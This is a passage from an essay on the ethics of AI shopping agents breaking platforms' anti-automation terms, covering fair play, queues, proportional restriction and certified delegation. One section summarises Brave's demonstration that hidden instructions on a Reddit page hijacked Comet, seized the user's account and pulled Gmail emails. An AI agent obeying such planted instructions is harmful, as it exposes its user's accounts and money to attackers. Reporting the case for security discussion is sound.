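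But honesty doesn't require obedience to a clause that the platform hasn't tried to enforce. If the woman's agent gives its name with every request and eBay's servers accept the order, the agent has hidden nothing. If it should still have refused to place the order, the reason must be eBay's ownership, or perhaps the promise the woman made when she joined. Amazon's rules also require more than openness. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reads Amazon's terms as confining agents to the public parts of the website. On that reading, an agent could identify itself honestly and still break the terms by signing in to pay.

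### The platform has to deal with the consequences

Defenders of the bans argue that whoever has to answer for fraud, returns and stolen accounts should decide which software may access customer accounts. When a thief orders a laptop with a customer's saved card, the customer usually calls the store rather than the company that made her browser. Kaba adds that Perplexity's own terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

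The danger is real. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions. The attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained emails from the user's Gmail. The same weakness in a shopping account could lead to unwanted orders and refunds that somebody has to pay for.

Constantin reports a related complaint from Amazon, that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin also reports that Meta had already said Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Meta may well be right, but Amazon can't check this from outside, and eBay can't inspect every agent that a customer might download. By the time a platform learns which agents are careless,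 some customers may have lost money. This is a good reason for an agent to follow security rules even when it is confident that it is safe. It is also some reason for a platform to exclude all agents until it can test them.

A platform's responsibility for accounts justifies only limited deference to its terms. It gives an agent reason to stop when a site asks for a human to confirm a payment, but not to obey a ban on comparing prices, because customers don't call Amazon when they find a product cheaper elsewhere. Kaba's letter also includes complaints unrelated to fraud or stolen accounts. Kaba objects that Comet doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery, an option that can speed up delivery and reduce the number of shipments, and that customers may miss Amazon's recommendations.

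A platform also weakens this argument when it passes responsibility to the customer. Target makes customers responsible for whatever an approved agent does in their accounts. If the woman must pay for the eleven lamps her agent orders by mistake, she has a better claim to choose the agent. Some risk of error is also acceptable when the shop bears the cost. A blind customer whose screen reader misreads a quantity box might order eleven lamps and return ten, but hardly anyone would conclude that the shop may ban screen readers.

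### A public text or a private judgment

An agent that reads eBay's clause can't tell why eBay wrote it. For example, thieves might be testing stolen cards on cheap household goods, and eBay might not want to publicize this. The agent would see only a harmless lamp with forty in stock. On this argument, the agent should obey because it knows too little to judge the harm reliably, whether or not eBay has any special moral authority.

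A written rule is also easier to check than an agent's judgment. In its lawsuit, Amazon stressed that its conditions are "publicly available to everyone", as quoted by Educated Guesswork. The customer, the platform and the developer can all read a clause and see whether the agent followed it. They would find it much harder to check how an agent weighed a seller's interests against a buyer's convenience, and the agent might weigh them differently next time. News/Media Alliance complains that agents often behave "unpredictably" even from their own users' point of view.

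In *Trinko*, Scalia warned that antitrust courts would struggle with large numbers of technical disputes and would make "false positive" errors, condemning conduct that the law ought to protect. A shopping agent has a few seconds to decide and hears only from its user, whereas a court hears both sides and can take months. If judges should hesitate to second-guess a firm's reasons for refusing to deal, an agent should hesitate more. The stakes are lower for a single lamp, but a mistake in a widely used model could recur across many accounts.

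Following the text also takes judgment. eBay bans "automated means" of access "for any purpose", which, read literally, covers a password manager that fills in a login box. Sensible readers make an exception because they think about what the clause is for, but that is the kind of judgment the agent was supposed to avoid by deferring to the text. It is also unclear whom the terms bind. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon had acknowledged that its conditions bind its users and not Perplexity. When a platform reserves the right to refuse any agent at its sole discretion, nobody can predict from the text which agents it will refuse.

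A rule can also be public without the platform having written it. "An agent may buy one item at the listed price, under its own name, unless the site blocks it" is as short as eBay's clause and at least as easy to check. Unlike this rule, eBay's already exists, which is a good reason to give it some weight in doubtful cases, such as when an agent can't tell whether the goods are scarce. It is a weaker reason to obey when the facts are as plain as they are with the lamp.

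### A nephew with the password

Now suppose the woman gives her eBay password to her nephew and pays him ten dollars to buy the lamp. eBay's ban on automation doesn't cover him, though a site can forbid customers to share their accounts. He wouldn't have to announce himself, but he should comply with eBay's security checks and shouldn't lie if eBay asked who was using the account. Most people would probably think it a small matter if he broke a ban on account sharing to buy one lamp.

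People would judge a nephew differently if he used his aunt's newspaper subscription to read the paper every morning than if he used it only to help her. Pattison and colleagues explain that a human delegate may get for free something he would otherwise have paid for. An AI agent reads nothing for its own pleasure, so the newspaper doesn't lose a customer. News/Media Alliance would answer that the developer may benefit instead, because Comet sends information from the customer's account to Perplexity's servers. EFF replies that those servers never contact Amazon directly and receive page contents only when the user asks the assistant for help. If a developer did keep and reuse the pages, it would be acting like a nephew who photocopies the newspaper for his friends. A rule against keeping the pages would prevent this while still letting the agent read them for its user.

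In August 2026 the appeals court treated Perplexity's agent as more like a browser than like a nephew shopping for his aunt, calling it "a tool, not a person", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports. But unlike either, a single company's agent can shop for millions of people at once, and a change to its software can alter what all of them buy. The nephew sees the advertisements and can do only so much shopping for his aunt, while a browser may have millions of users, but each of them still does the shopping. A platform that has never objected to people shopping for relatives can therefore reasonably want an agreement with Perplexity.

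## The case that self-interested clauses still protect other customers

Suppose a ticket seller allows two seats per person, and a man uses six false accounts to buy twelve. He has broken the seller's terms, but the fans who kept to the limit and got no seats have the best reason to complain. Their complaint doesn't depend on why the seller set the limit. Even a clause written for profit can require something that customers owe one another, so an agent can have reason to follow it without giving any weight to the platform's wishes.

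### What customers owe one another

This reply rests on the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart first stated concisely in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, Hart wrote, those who have obeyed "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited" from that obedience. Officials may enforce the rules, but members owe their obedience to one another. By this reasoning, the man with six accounts has wronged the other fans.

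John Rawls set out the conditions more fully in 1964. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must require some sacrifice, or at least limit people's freedom, and a person who doesn't cooperate must still be able to enjoy the benefits. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme then has a duty to do his part. A purchase limit fits these conditions well, because each fan gives up the chance to buy extra seats and gets a better chance of buying one at all.

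Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, argued that the duty of fair play doesn't depend on whether a breach hurts anyone. He imagined a neighbourhood that bans evening lawn watering to maintain water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. A resident who ignores the ban doesn't lower anyone's pressure, but he still takes advantage of the neighbours who follow it. If Simmons is right, an agent that checks only whether a purchase leaves somebody worse off can still act unfairly.

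### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in 1974. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and assign every adult a day to entertain the others. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the music. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thought you surely don't have to take your turn. Otherwise any group could put you in its debt by giving you things you never asked for, and a platform could demand obedience to any rule that happened to benefit its customers.

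Simmons answered that benefits create a duty only for people who have accepted them, by trying to get them or by taking them willingly and knowingly. His example is Jones, who angrily refuses to help pay for a neighbourhood well and then fetches water from it every night. Jones never agreed to the scheme and nobody misses the water, but he is plainly a free rider. Someone who joins a ticket sale is more like Jones, who had to go to the well, than like someone who hears music through the window and can't easily avoid it.

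The political philosopher George Klosko gave a different answer, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). He argued that people can owe their share without having accepted anything, as long as the goods are worth the effort, are indispensable to a satisfactory life, and come with a fair division of benefits and burdens. This might cover a hospital's booking system, but applying it to concert seats or desk lamps would be a stretch, so for most platforms the argument has to rest on acceptance.

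Simmons thought that people accept a benefit, in the sense fair play requires, only if they understand that it comes from cooperation. He doubted that most citizens see government this way, since they tend to think they have bought its services with their taxes. Customers are even more likely to think this about a company that charges them a fee. But most people recognise that they share a queue with the others in it. Fair play therefore supports a rule against jumping the queue much better than it supports a platform's terms as a whole.

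### A thousand people and a hundred places

Suppose 1,000 people each want one of 100 places on a boat trip. Booking opens at ten, and everybody is equally quick, so each person has a 10 percent chance. Then 50 of them send AI agents that always get in first. Those 50 people are certain of a place, and the other 950 compete for the remaining 50 places, so each has a chance of about 5.3 percent. Without the agents, the 50 users would have expected five places between them, so the extra 45 come from everyone else.

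| People who send an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | – |

If everybody sends an equally fast agent, each person's chance is back to 10 percent, and at three dollars per agent the group has spent $3,000 for no gain. Nobody can safely stop, because a person who gives up her agent while the other 999 keep theirs has no chance. All of them, including the people who would be first to break the rule, would do better if everyone followed a rule against agents.

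The second row of the table shows a problem for agents that judge each purchase by its effects. The first agent lowers each of the other 999 people's chance of getting a place by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which none of them would notice, but together they lose nine-tenths of a place. An agent that looks for one badly harmed person will miss this harm. It has to add up the small losses, and it should also consider that other copies of the same model may be making the same choice for the other 49 users.

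The example depends on speed deciding who gets in. If the boat company drew names at random and allowed one entry per person, an agent would give its user no advantage, so the entry limit would protect other customers without a ban on agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which well-resourced users' agents keep taking scarce appointments or chances to bid, and suggests that platforms respond with caps or priority queues. Such measures can still leave out people who have no agent or don't want one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which discusses fair ways for agents to divide shared resources, points out that these people need extra protection.

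### Queues, auctions and bookings

John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, use the principle of fair play to argue that once a reasonably just queue exists, those who jump it break a duty of fairness to the people in it. They deny, however, that arriving first gives anyone a right to be served first. If people line up for a scarce flu drug before the government has decided how to share it out, the government doesn't have to serve them in that order.

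In their supermarket example, a shopper with two items who pushes in front of your full cart makes you angry, even if the switch saves time overall. If she uses the express checkout instead, she still gets served before you, but you probably don't mind, because she is following rules that shoppers generally accept. John and Millum add that owners have some freedom to decide how to distribute their goods. A ticket seller can therefore choose between a queue and a lottery, and perhaps even open a separate lane for agents. Once the seller has chosen a reasonably fair method and fans are following it, an agent that bypasses it wrongs those fans.

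Queues appeal to people partly because everyone in them has to give up time. UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services* describes six studies by Franklin Shaddy and Anuj Shah, in which people tended to rate waiting as the fairest way to share out scarce goods. Everyone has the same number of hours in a day, and a person who spends some of them in line shows how much she wants what is being sold. An agent can wait all night while its user sleeps, so its place in the queue shows very little about how much the user wants it.

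Queues are harder for some people than for others, though. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Sandel on Queuing*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Sandel, objects that queuing only replaces money with time as the currency. Shaddy and Shah's participants thought it less fair to make people collect food benefits in person once they learned that some applicants worked during office hours. A nurse who is on shift when booking opens has a good case for sending an agent. If it takes one place at the back of the queue and moves at the same pace as everyone else, the others are no worse off than if she had queued herself. The philosopher Johann Go argues that queues also express people's equal standing, and an agent that waits its turn is compatible with that.

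Auctions differ because they reward the highest bid, not the earliest arrival. An agent that bids up to its user's real limit takes nothing that the rules promise to another bidder. Waiting until the final second so that no human has time to respond is more objectionable. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* (2026) describes eBay's ban on shopping agents as partly an attempt to stop bots from outpacing human buyers and from scalping, which means buying scarce goods to resell at a higher price. Those aims are a good reason to restrict last-second bids and bulk purchases of rare trainers, but not the purchase of one lamp that is in plentiful supply.

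An agent making bookings can be unfair to other customers even if it isn't fast. If told to find a table for Friday, it might reserve one at each of five restaurants and cancel four that afternoon. Other diners would be turned away from those four restaurants, which would then have empty tables. People could always do this by hand, but an agent spares them the nuisance of making the extra reservations. A limit on simultaneous bookings would protect the restaurants' income and keep tables available for other diners.

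### Why platforms often want fair rules too

A ticket seller that cared only about today's income would auction every seat. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area how a football team should distribute scarce tickets. Sixty-eight percent said a queue was fairest, 28 percent chose a lottery and 4 percent chose an auction. Three-quarters called the auction the least fair.

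A company has reason to care about such opinions if customers will punish it for ignoring them. In one of the same paper's experiments, students could share $10 equally with someone who had earlier divided money fairly, or $12 equally with someone who had not. Seventy-four percent chose the fair person, giving up a dollar each. A dollar is much easier to give up than a favourite band, but *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (Shaddy and Shah, 2021) provides some evidence from shopping as well. People say they are less likely to buy from a firm when they think it has allocated scarce goods unfairly.

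Nike appears to have had this worry about SNKRS, its app for selling limited-edition shoes. In 2021 the magazine Complex saw slides from an internal meeting, which included the warning "we are at risk of losing our most sneaker-obsessed consumer" and described customers moving to New Balance and smaller brands. The head of the app told colleagues that its fairness scores were in the mid-20s and needed to be in the 80s. Nike's *Inside SNKRS*, a page for customers, estimates that bots make up 10 to 50 percent of entries, depending on the shoe's popularity, and mentions measures against them in the terms of sale. Keeping bots out protects Nike's sales and gives people who enter by hand better odds.

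Bots were only part of Nike's problem. The head of the app mostly blamed a shortage of shoes. According to one slide, Nike had met 7 percent of demand over the past year, so most customers would have gone without shoes even if there had been no bots.

Ticket bots can also harm sellers directly, which gives sellers a strong reason to enforce rules against them. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) reports that bots are delaying presales and contributing to cancellations.

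But platforms have less to fear from angry customers who can't go elsewhere. Someone unhappy with Nike can buy New Balance, but a fan who wants to see a particular singer usually has to use whichever company sells the tickets. Shearer (2026) argues in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that ticket platforms exploit this lack of choice by charging excessive fees.

A platform may even earn more when its own rule fails. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Ticketmaster let brokers use thousands of fake accounts to get past purchase limits, then collected fees on both the original sale and the resale (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster says it enforces its limits and calls the lawsuit misguided. In September 2026 a judge allowed the case to go ahead, without settling who is right. If the allegation is true, the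 limit still protects fans, but they can't rely on Ticketmaster's self-interest to enforce it. An agent would still have a reason to respect the limit, because it would owe that to the fans who did.

### Where fair play runs out

Fair play applies most clearly to a rival good, meaning something that one person's use takes away from others, such as a seat or an appointment. It can also apply to a shared burden. If customers limit how often they reload a page so that the site stays usable, an agent that reloads it constantly takes advantage of them. Some online communities also depend on members not sending agents in their place, because a member who does so gets other people's company without giving them his own. Even Pattison and colleagues accept that support groups and other forums for humans may have good reason to keep agents out.

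The duty also depends on other people actually following the rule. Simmons thought that a resident couldn't excuse himself by pointing to neighbours who shirked, because he would still be exploiting those who did their part. This seems right when a tenth of the entries in a shoe launch come from bots. But if nearly everyone uses an agent, there is little restraint left to exploit, and a person who holds back gives up her chance and barely helps anyone else. It's hard to say where between these cases the duty lapses.

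Finally, the rule has to apply to everyone. According to MediaPost, eBay's ban exempts OpenAI's agent. If that agent could jump ahead in a sale of scarce goods, customers who obeyed the ban would be like the 950 people in the boat example, and OpenAI's users would be like the lucky 50. An exemption does much less damage if approved agents have to wait their turn. Simmons held that people treated badly by a scheme still owe something for the benefits they accept, but only in proportion to those benefits. An unfair exemption may therefore weaken the duty to obey the ban without ending it.

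eBay's ban is probably a mixed clause, one that protects other customers and the platform's income to a substantial degree. MediaPost also describes a new eBay advertising rule under which one person's click on a promoted listing can make the seller owe an advertising fee when someone else buys the item within 30 days. Keeping outside agents away makes such charges harder to check. Fair play among buyers gives an agent no reason to help eBay with that.

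A ban on software that reads prices may meet none of the three conditions. Reading a price doesn't use it up. Other shoppers aren't holding back, since they can compare prices by hand, and the platform may exempt its partners from the ban. Programs that read prices often enough to slow the site do impose a shared burden, but a limit on requests would deal with it. Shoppers who look at advertisements arguably fund the site for those who don't, but few of them think of this as a sacrifice they make for one another, so it isn't cooperation in Simmons's sense.

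A defender of eBay could still use Simmons's lawn example against the woman who wants the lamp. The defender would argue that a broad ban is easy to understand, so she should follow it even where it does no good, just as the resident should leave his lawn dry even when there is plenty of water pressure. The argument would be strong if other customers were giving up their own agents to keep sales fair. But most of them now probably buy by hand out of habit and have never read the clause, so her agent isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint. If the seller had only one lamp left and a dozen people were queuing for it, her agent should still wait its turn.

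## Middle positions: restrictions that must be justified by concrete harm

Fair play gives the woman's agent a reason to wait its turn when one lamp is left, but not when there are forty. eBay's clause forbids the purchase in both cases. Two papers from July 2026 propose rules that would keep the useful part of such a ban and remove the rest. Pattison and colleagues would let a platform restrict a user's agent only to prevent concrete harm. Zhang and Xu would give agents a protected right of access once they meet a safety standard. Both papers concern the rules that platforms should face, which leaves open how an agent should act when a platform's terms don't meet those rules.

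### Delegation and transparency

Pattison and colleagues begin with delegation, the principle that if the woman may buy the lamp, her agent ordinarily may too. They support this by comparing the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them. A hospital that ignores the relative overrides the patient. The comparison fits a customer who can't use a shop without help better than it fits the woman, who could click the button herself. Her case depends more on their comparison with choosing a browser. The appeals court that called Perplexity's agent a tool took a related view. According to Techdirt, the court said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under US hacking law.

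Delegation also limits what the agent may do. Under agency law, which covers people who act for others, a delegate owes loyalty, care and obedience to the person she represents. An agent that buys the lamp and also copies eBay's pages to train its developer's next model has gone beyond its instructions, and Pattison and colleagues count that as wrongdoing.

Under the principle of transparency, agents should identify themselves and platforms should disclose when they block agents. Otherwise, a customer whose agent keeps failing at the checkout can't tell whether the agent is bad or the shop is obstructing it, so she doesn't know which to replace. Pattison and colleagues think transparency is the easiest of their ideas to turn into law, and they describe a US Senate draft, the AI AGENT Act, as close to their approach.

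### Proportional restriction

Their principle of proportional restriction determines which bans survive. A platform may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means. A risk is concrete if there is evidence of it for the kind of agent in question. The evidence can come from past incidents, or from tests in which researchers attack an agent and find a credible way for it to cause harm. The restriction must then meet three conditions, which Pattison and colleagues take from constitutional law:

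1. It is well suited to its aim.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive rule would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose a shop bans all agents because they slow down its website. The ban serves that aim by reducing requests, but it isn't necessary if a limit of one request per second would keep the site just as fast. The third condition matters when nothing milder works. A theatre might find that only a total ban on agents prevents one fraudulent booking a year, while the ban deprives hundreds of disabled customers of help they rely on. The ban would be necessary to prevent the fraud, but the harm to those customers would outweigh the benefit.

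Pattison and colleagues think a platform may legitimately restrict agents to control the load on its servers, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy, or stop dangerous purchases such as controlled drugs. It may also stop an agent from doing what would be illegal for its user, such as insider trading. They think it is probably illegitimate to restrict agents to lock in customers' data, protect a competitive position, or guard against purely speculative dangers. Nor may a platform use security as a pretext for favouring its own agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) points out that the big platforms already have an advantage in building agents because they have so much user data to train them with. If they can also shut out rival agents, customers may be left with only the platforms' own.

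Banks are a harder test of these lists than eBay. Neely (2026) reports in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now block agents from customer accounts, citing security. The banks wouldn't have to wait for a theft to justify a block, because Brave's demonstration of prompt injection against Comet is already evidence of the risk. It is less clear whether they need to block agents completely. They could let agents read balances but not move money, though a hijacked agent could still leak what it read.

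Constitutional courts use this kind of test on governments, which citizens can't easily avoid. Nobody expects a corner shop that bans phones to prove that the ban is necessary. Pattison and colleagues answer that private actors with power over other people's lawful conduct should also have to justify their restrictions. Boulos, a co-author of their paper, has elsewhere compared the power of the large platforms to "a form of private government". That comparison fits a marketplace that many sellers depend on, but not a potter who sells mugs from her own website. The principle would be more convincing if it required stronger justification from platforms that customers can't easily leave.

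Whether a ban meets the condition of necessity also depends on how much a milder rule would cost the platform. eBay could perhaps inspect every agent individually instead of banning them, but this might be very expensive. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, objects that mandatory access would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the technical standards. eBay could tolerate the woman's agent without rebuilding anything, since the agent can use the same pages she does, but it would need new systems to tell careful agents from careless ones. Pattison and colleagues accept infrastructure costs as a legitimate concern, so they should probably not count a much more expensive rule as a real alternative.

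Rinehart's more practical objection is that human shoppers are slow, while a company can run many copies of an agent at once. This is a good argument for limits on speed and volume, which the test allows, but it doesn't show that one purchase at ordinary speed is a problem.

Some of the milder tools already exist. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that customers of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, can now act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. A site with this option will find it harder to argue that it must ban the agent altogether. Cloudflare itself argues in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that a website and its customer should keep the same relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. However, its argument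 is mainly about agents that run on a company's servers, and an agent in the woman's own browser is harder to recognize.

### Advertising and the funding of websites

Pattison and colleagues write that protecting advertising "may also turn out to be" an illegitimate reason to block agents. They reason that an agent that ignores advertisements has the same effect as a legal ad blocker. But websites can survive ad blockers as long as enough visitors don't use them. If most people eventually send agents instead of visiting, a site that depends on advertising could lose nearly all its income.

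Pattison and colleagues find that this worry "rings rather hollow" when large platforms raise it, because publishers accuse the same platforms of displaying their content and keeping the income. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the accusation some support. The AI summaries it examined in Google's search results cited 61,212 web addresses over 40 days, and just over half of those pages carried advertisements. Google's own advertisements appear in a separate part of the results page, so the summaries don't displace them. The study did not measure how much money the cited sites lost.

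This is a good reply to Google but not to a small recipe website, which has taken nobody else's income and may lose readers to Google's summaries now and to agents later.

For sites like this, Pattison and colleagues point to new sources of income. Some publishers already sell AI companies the right to use their articles. Agents could also pay a few cents for each page they read. Such payments have been held back partly because people don't want to stop and decide whether an article is worth three cents, but an agent could decide for them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that a publisher could attach an advertisement to its content, which the agent would pass on, and earn money when the user saw it. This would require either a technical standard that makes agents carry the advertisements or an agreement by agent companies to share revenue with publishers. Users who chose an agent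 partly to avoid advertisements might object.

None of this helps a site that runs out of money before the new payments arrive. Pattison and colleagues reply that proportional restriction permits "cost-based restrictions" when a platform's needs are at stake. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about advertising, since the cost in question is lost advertising income. The most sensible way to do so is to let a site charge agents but not ban them. Neely reports that Yelp, the review site, admits only agents that pay for its data. A reasonable fee pays for the reviews and leaves users free to choose an agent, but a high enough fee amounts to a ban.

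Rijo describes a Cloudflare control that blocks some agents only on pages with advertisements. This is much narrower than a ban on the whole site, but Pattison and colleagues would have trouble accepting it because its main purpose is to protect advertising. They should probably accept it for the recipe site, at least until agents can pay. eBay has a weaker case for charging or blocking agents, because it still earns its commission when they buy.

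### Places meant for people

Another objection is that agents could crowd people out of places built for them. Pattison and colleagues discuss an AI agent that Wikipedia's volunteers banned in 2026, and accept that hundreds like it might overwhelm the volunteers. They also consider the fear of a "dead internet", where agents produce nearly everything and people no longer spend time there. They reply that proportional restriction already lets a site block agents where there is clear harm. They make an exception for support groups and similar forums, but want it to be rare and to need a concrete justification.

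That works for Wikipedia, where volunteers can count the edits they have to check, but it works less well for a support group for bereaved parents. Even if every agent were polite and helpful, the group would suffer because its members could no longer be sure they were talking to other parents. Many members might leave before anyone had gathered evidence of this, so the group shouldn't have to prove harm before it keeps agents out.

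The principle of delegation doesn't really apply to a support group for bereaved parents. A parent's right to join is a right to take part in person, so blocking her agent doesn't take away anything she was entitled to delegate. This is a firmer defence for the group than arguing for an exception to the principle. eBay can't use the same defence, because a sale doesn't depend on who places the order.

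Zhang and Xu note that an agent that summarizes a user's private conversations also reads what her friends wrote, though they never authorized it. Her permission to use her account can't waive their privacy.

### Who should control the account

Zhang and Xu narrowly define a delegation right as a customer's authority to operate her own account through software. She can withdraw that authority at any time, and the agent acts in her name and can do only what her account already allows. The right gives her no claim to the platform's servers or data.

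Giving the platform the final say over agents can create a problem that economists call hold-up. Suppose a company spends a year making its agent work well on eBay. Once the company has made that investment, eBay can threaten to block the agent unless the company hands over much of the gain. A company that expects this may invest less or not build the agent at all.

Zhang and Xu work out how the gain is divided using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join a project one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

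An example with invented numbers, not Zhang and Xu's, shows how much a veto is worth. An agent that shops on a marketplace creates a gain of 90. The user, the agent's developer and the platform must all take part to produce any of it if the platform can veto the agent. Whoever joins last therefore adds the whole 90. Each is last in two of the six possible orders of joining, so each gets 30.

Now suppose the platform loses its veto, and the user and developer can get 60 without its consent. The agent works, but less well than with the platform's help.

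| Order of arrival | User adds | Developer adds | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, developer, platform | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| User, platform, developer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Developer, user, platform | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Developer, platform, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform, user, developer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Platform, developer, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 10 |

All three still do best by cooperating, so the total remains 90. But the user and developer now get 40 each and the platform gets 10, because the user and developer have an alternative if the platform refuses. Of the platform's earlier share of 30, 20 came from its power to refuse.

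Hold-up arises when someone has to spend money first. If the developer must spend 35 to build the agent, a share of 30 leaves it with a loss of 5, so it doesn't build, and the three parties miss out on a net gain of 55. Without the veto, the developer's share of 40 covers the cost, and even the platform is better off, with 10 instead of nothing. A platform could avoid this by promising the developer a larger share in advance, but Zhang and Xu think such promises are hard to write because agents, websites and security threats keep changing. eBay did reach an agreement with OpenAI, so hold-up is probably a bigger danger for small developers that eBay has no reason to seek a deal with.

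The same reasoning can favour the platform. If it must spend 20 before any agent can shop there, it gains 10 with a veto and loses 10 without one. The Supreme Court had this worry in *Trinko*, that firms build less when they have to share. Zhang and Xu mostly avoid the problem by assuming that what the user and developer can achieve alone doesn't depend on how much the platform has invested. That assumption is hard to believe for an agent shopping on eBay, which needs eBay's pages to load and its payments to work.

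### What the bargain leaves out

The Shapley value measures bargaining power, so it doesn't show that the user deserves 40 or that the platform deserves 10. It also leaves out everybody outside the bargain. Suppose the agents' shopping costs other customers 100 through slower pages and missed deals. The user, developer and platform still share their 90, but people as a whole are worse off by 10. Taking away the platform's veto changes how the 90 is divided but doesn't help the other customers. Keeping the veto may not help them either, because the platform earns 30 by letting the agent in.

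Zhang and Xu include a cost for privacy leaks, fraud and overloaded servers, and they use it to argue against giving users complete control. In their formula, a developer that makes its agent safer gets only one-third of the benefit. If $3 million spent on security would prevent $6 million of losses, the developer would gain only $2 million and wouldn't spend the money.

This probably understates the problem, because the formula divides the loss among the user, the developer and the platform as if no one else bore any of it. When a stranger is harmed, such as a fan who can't get a seat, the developer may bear none of the loss and have no financial reason to prevent it.

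### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which an agent that meets a published safety standard gets protected access, and the platform can no longer refuse it just because it is software. The platform can still refuse agents that don't meet the standard. To qualify, an agent would have to show, among other things, that it acts only with its user's permission, keeps records, respects limits on traffic and collects no more data than the task requires. Certificates would cover particular tasks, so an agent approved to compare lamps wouldn't automatically be allowed to buy one.

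Certified delegation would do more than prove an agent's identity, because it would also limit how websites may treat the agent. Cloudflare already lets developers apply to join a list of agents that identify themselves by cryptographic signature, but each website still chooses how to treat them.

In the model, expected harm is *K* = *ρ₀* / (1 + *ρ₁i*), where *i* is what the developer invests in the agent, *ρ₀* is the harm if it invests nothing, and *ρ₁* is how effectively investment reduces harm. The standard sets a maximum for *K*. With Zhang and Xu's values of 0.15 for *ρ₀* and 2 for *ρ₁*, investing one unit reduces the harm to 0.05, and investing two reduces it to 0.03. A developer that wants protected access under a limit of 0.03 must invest at least two units. A limit that is too loose lets in unsafe agents, but if it is too strict, developers don't apply and the platform keeps its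 veto over nearly everyone.

Zhang and Xu ran simulations to compare the three arrangements. Total welfare was 8.78 when the platform had control, 8.99 when the user did, and 9.86 under certification with the best possible standard. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from any real platform.

In this illustration, removing the platform's veto raises welfare by only about 2 percent, so hold-up does little damage. Certification raises welfare much more, to 0.87 above its level under user control, but hardly any of that gain comes from safety, because expected harm falls by only about 0.02.

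Most of the gain arises because the model has a single kind of investment that makes an agent both safer and better at its job, a simplification that Zhang and Xu acknowledge. A standard that forces developers to invest in safety then also gives users a more capable agent. In reality, keeping better records won't help an agent find a nicer lamp. Certification beats both alternatives only when the limit lies between 0.022 and 0.047, about a sixth of the range they tried. The simulations show that a well-chosen standard could work, but they give little reason to expect a large benefit.

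### Who has to justify themselves first

Proportional restriction requires the platform to give a reason before it blocks the agent, while certified delegation requires the agent to show first that it is safe. In the lamp case, Pattison and colleagues would let the agent in, because eBay's worries about fast bots don't apply to one lamp out of forty. Zhang and Xu would let eBay refuse the agent until it had a certificate. As long as nobody issues certificates that bind eBay, their proposal leaves eBay's ban in force.

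Two other proposals divide the burden differently. PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* describes one from January 2026 by the researchers Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin. Under their proposal, a person could use an agent on any site open to her if the agent used her login, followed her directions, identified itself and took no more data than the transaction needed. Platforms could set reasonable security requirements but couldn't ban agents outright. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* suggests that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission determines where it may act. This would let eBay keep its entire ban, because an agent would need eBay's permission to act on its marketplace.

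For an agent deciding what to do today, the harm a mistake could cause is a better guide than any single rule about which side must justify itself first. The woman can return a lamp, so if her agent identifies itself, stays within her instructions and finds no sign of scarcity, it can reasonably buy the lamp without waiting for eBay to justify its clause. It shouldn't apply the same presumption to her savings, because a hijacked agent could empty her bank account in seconds. The agent's confidence in its own security is poor evidence, since a badly secured agent might be just as confident. It should wait to use her account until someone other than its developer has tested it, even if the bank's published terms give no reason for keeping it out.

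## Does clicking "I agree" create a moral duty?

The woman who wants the lamp clicked "I agree" when she joined eBay. If that click was a promise to follow eBay's rules, an agent that buys the lamp for her is helping her break her word. The agent might then have reason to refuse, even though the purchase hurts nobody and eBay wrote the clause for its own benefit.

This argument works only if the click binds her morally as well as legally, her duty covers a clause she has probably never seen, and that duty matters to an agent that agreed to nothing. She could, for instance, have a duty to pay for what she buys on eBay without having a duty to place every order by hand.

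### Promising and consenting

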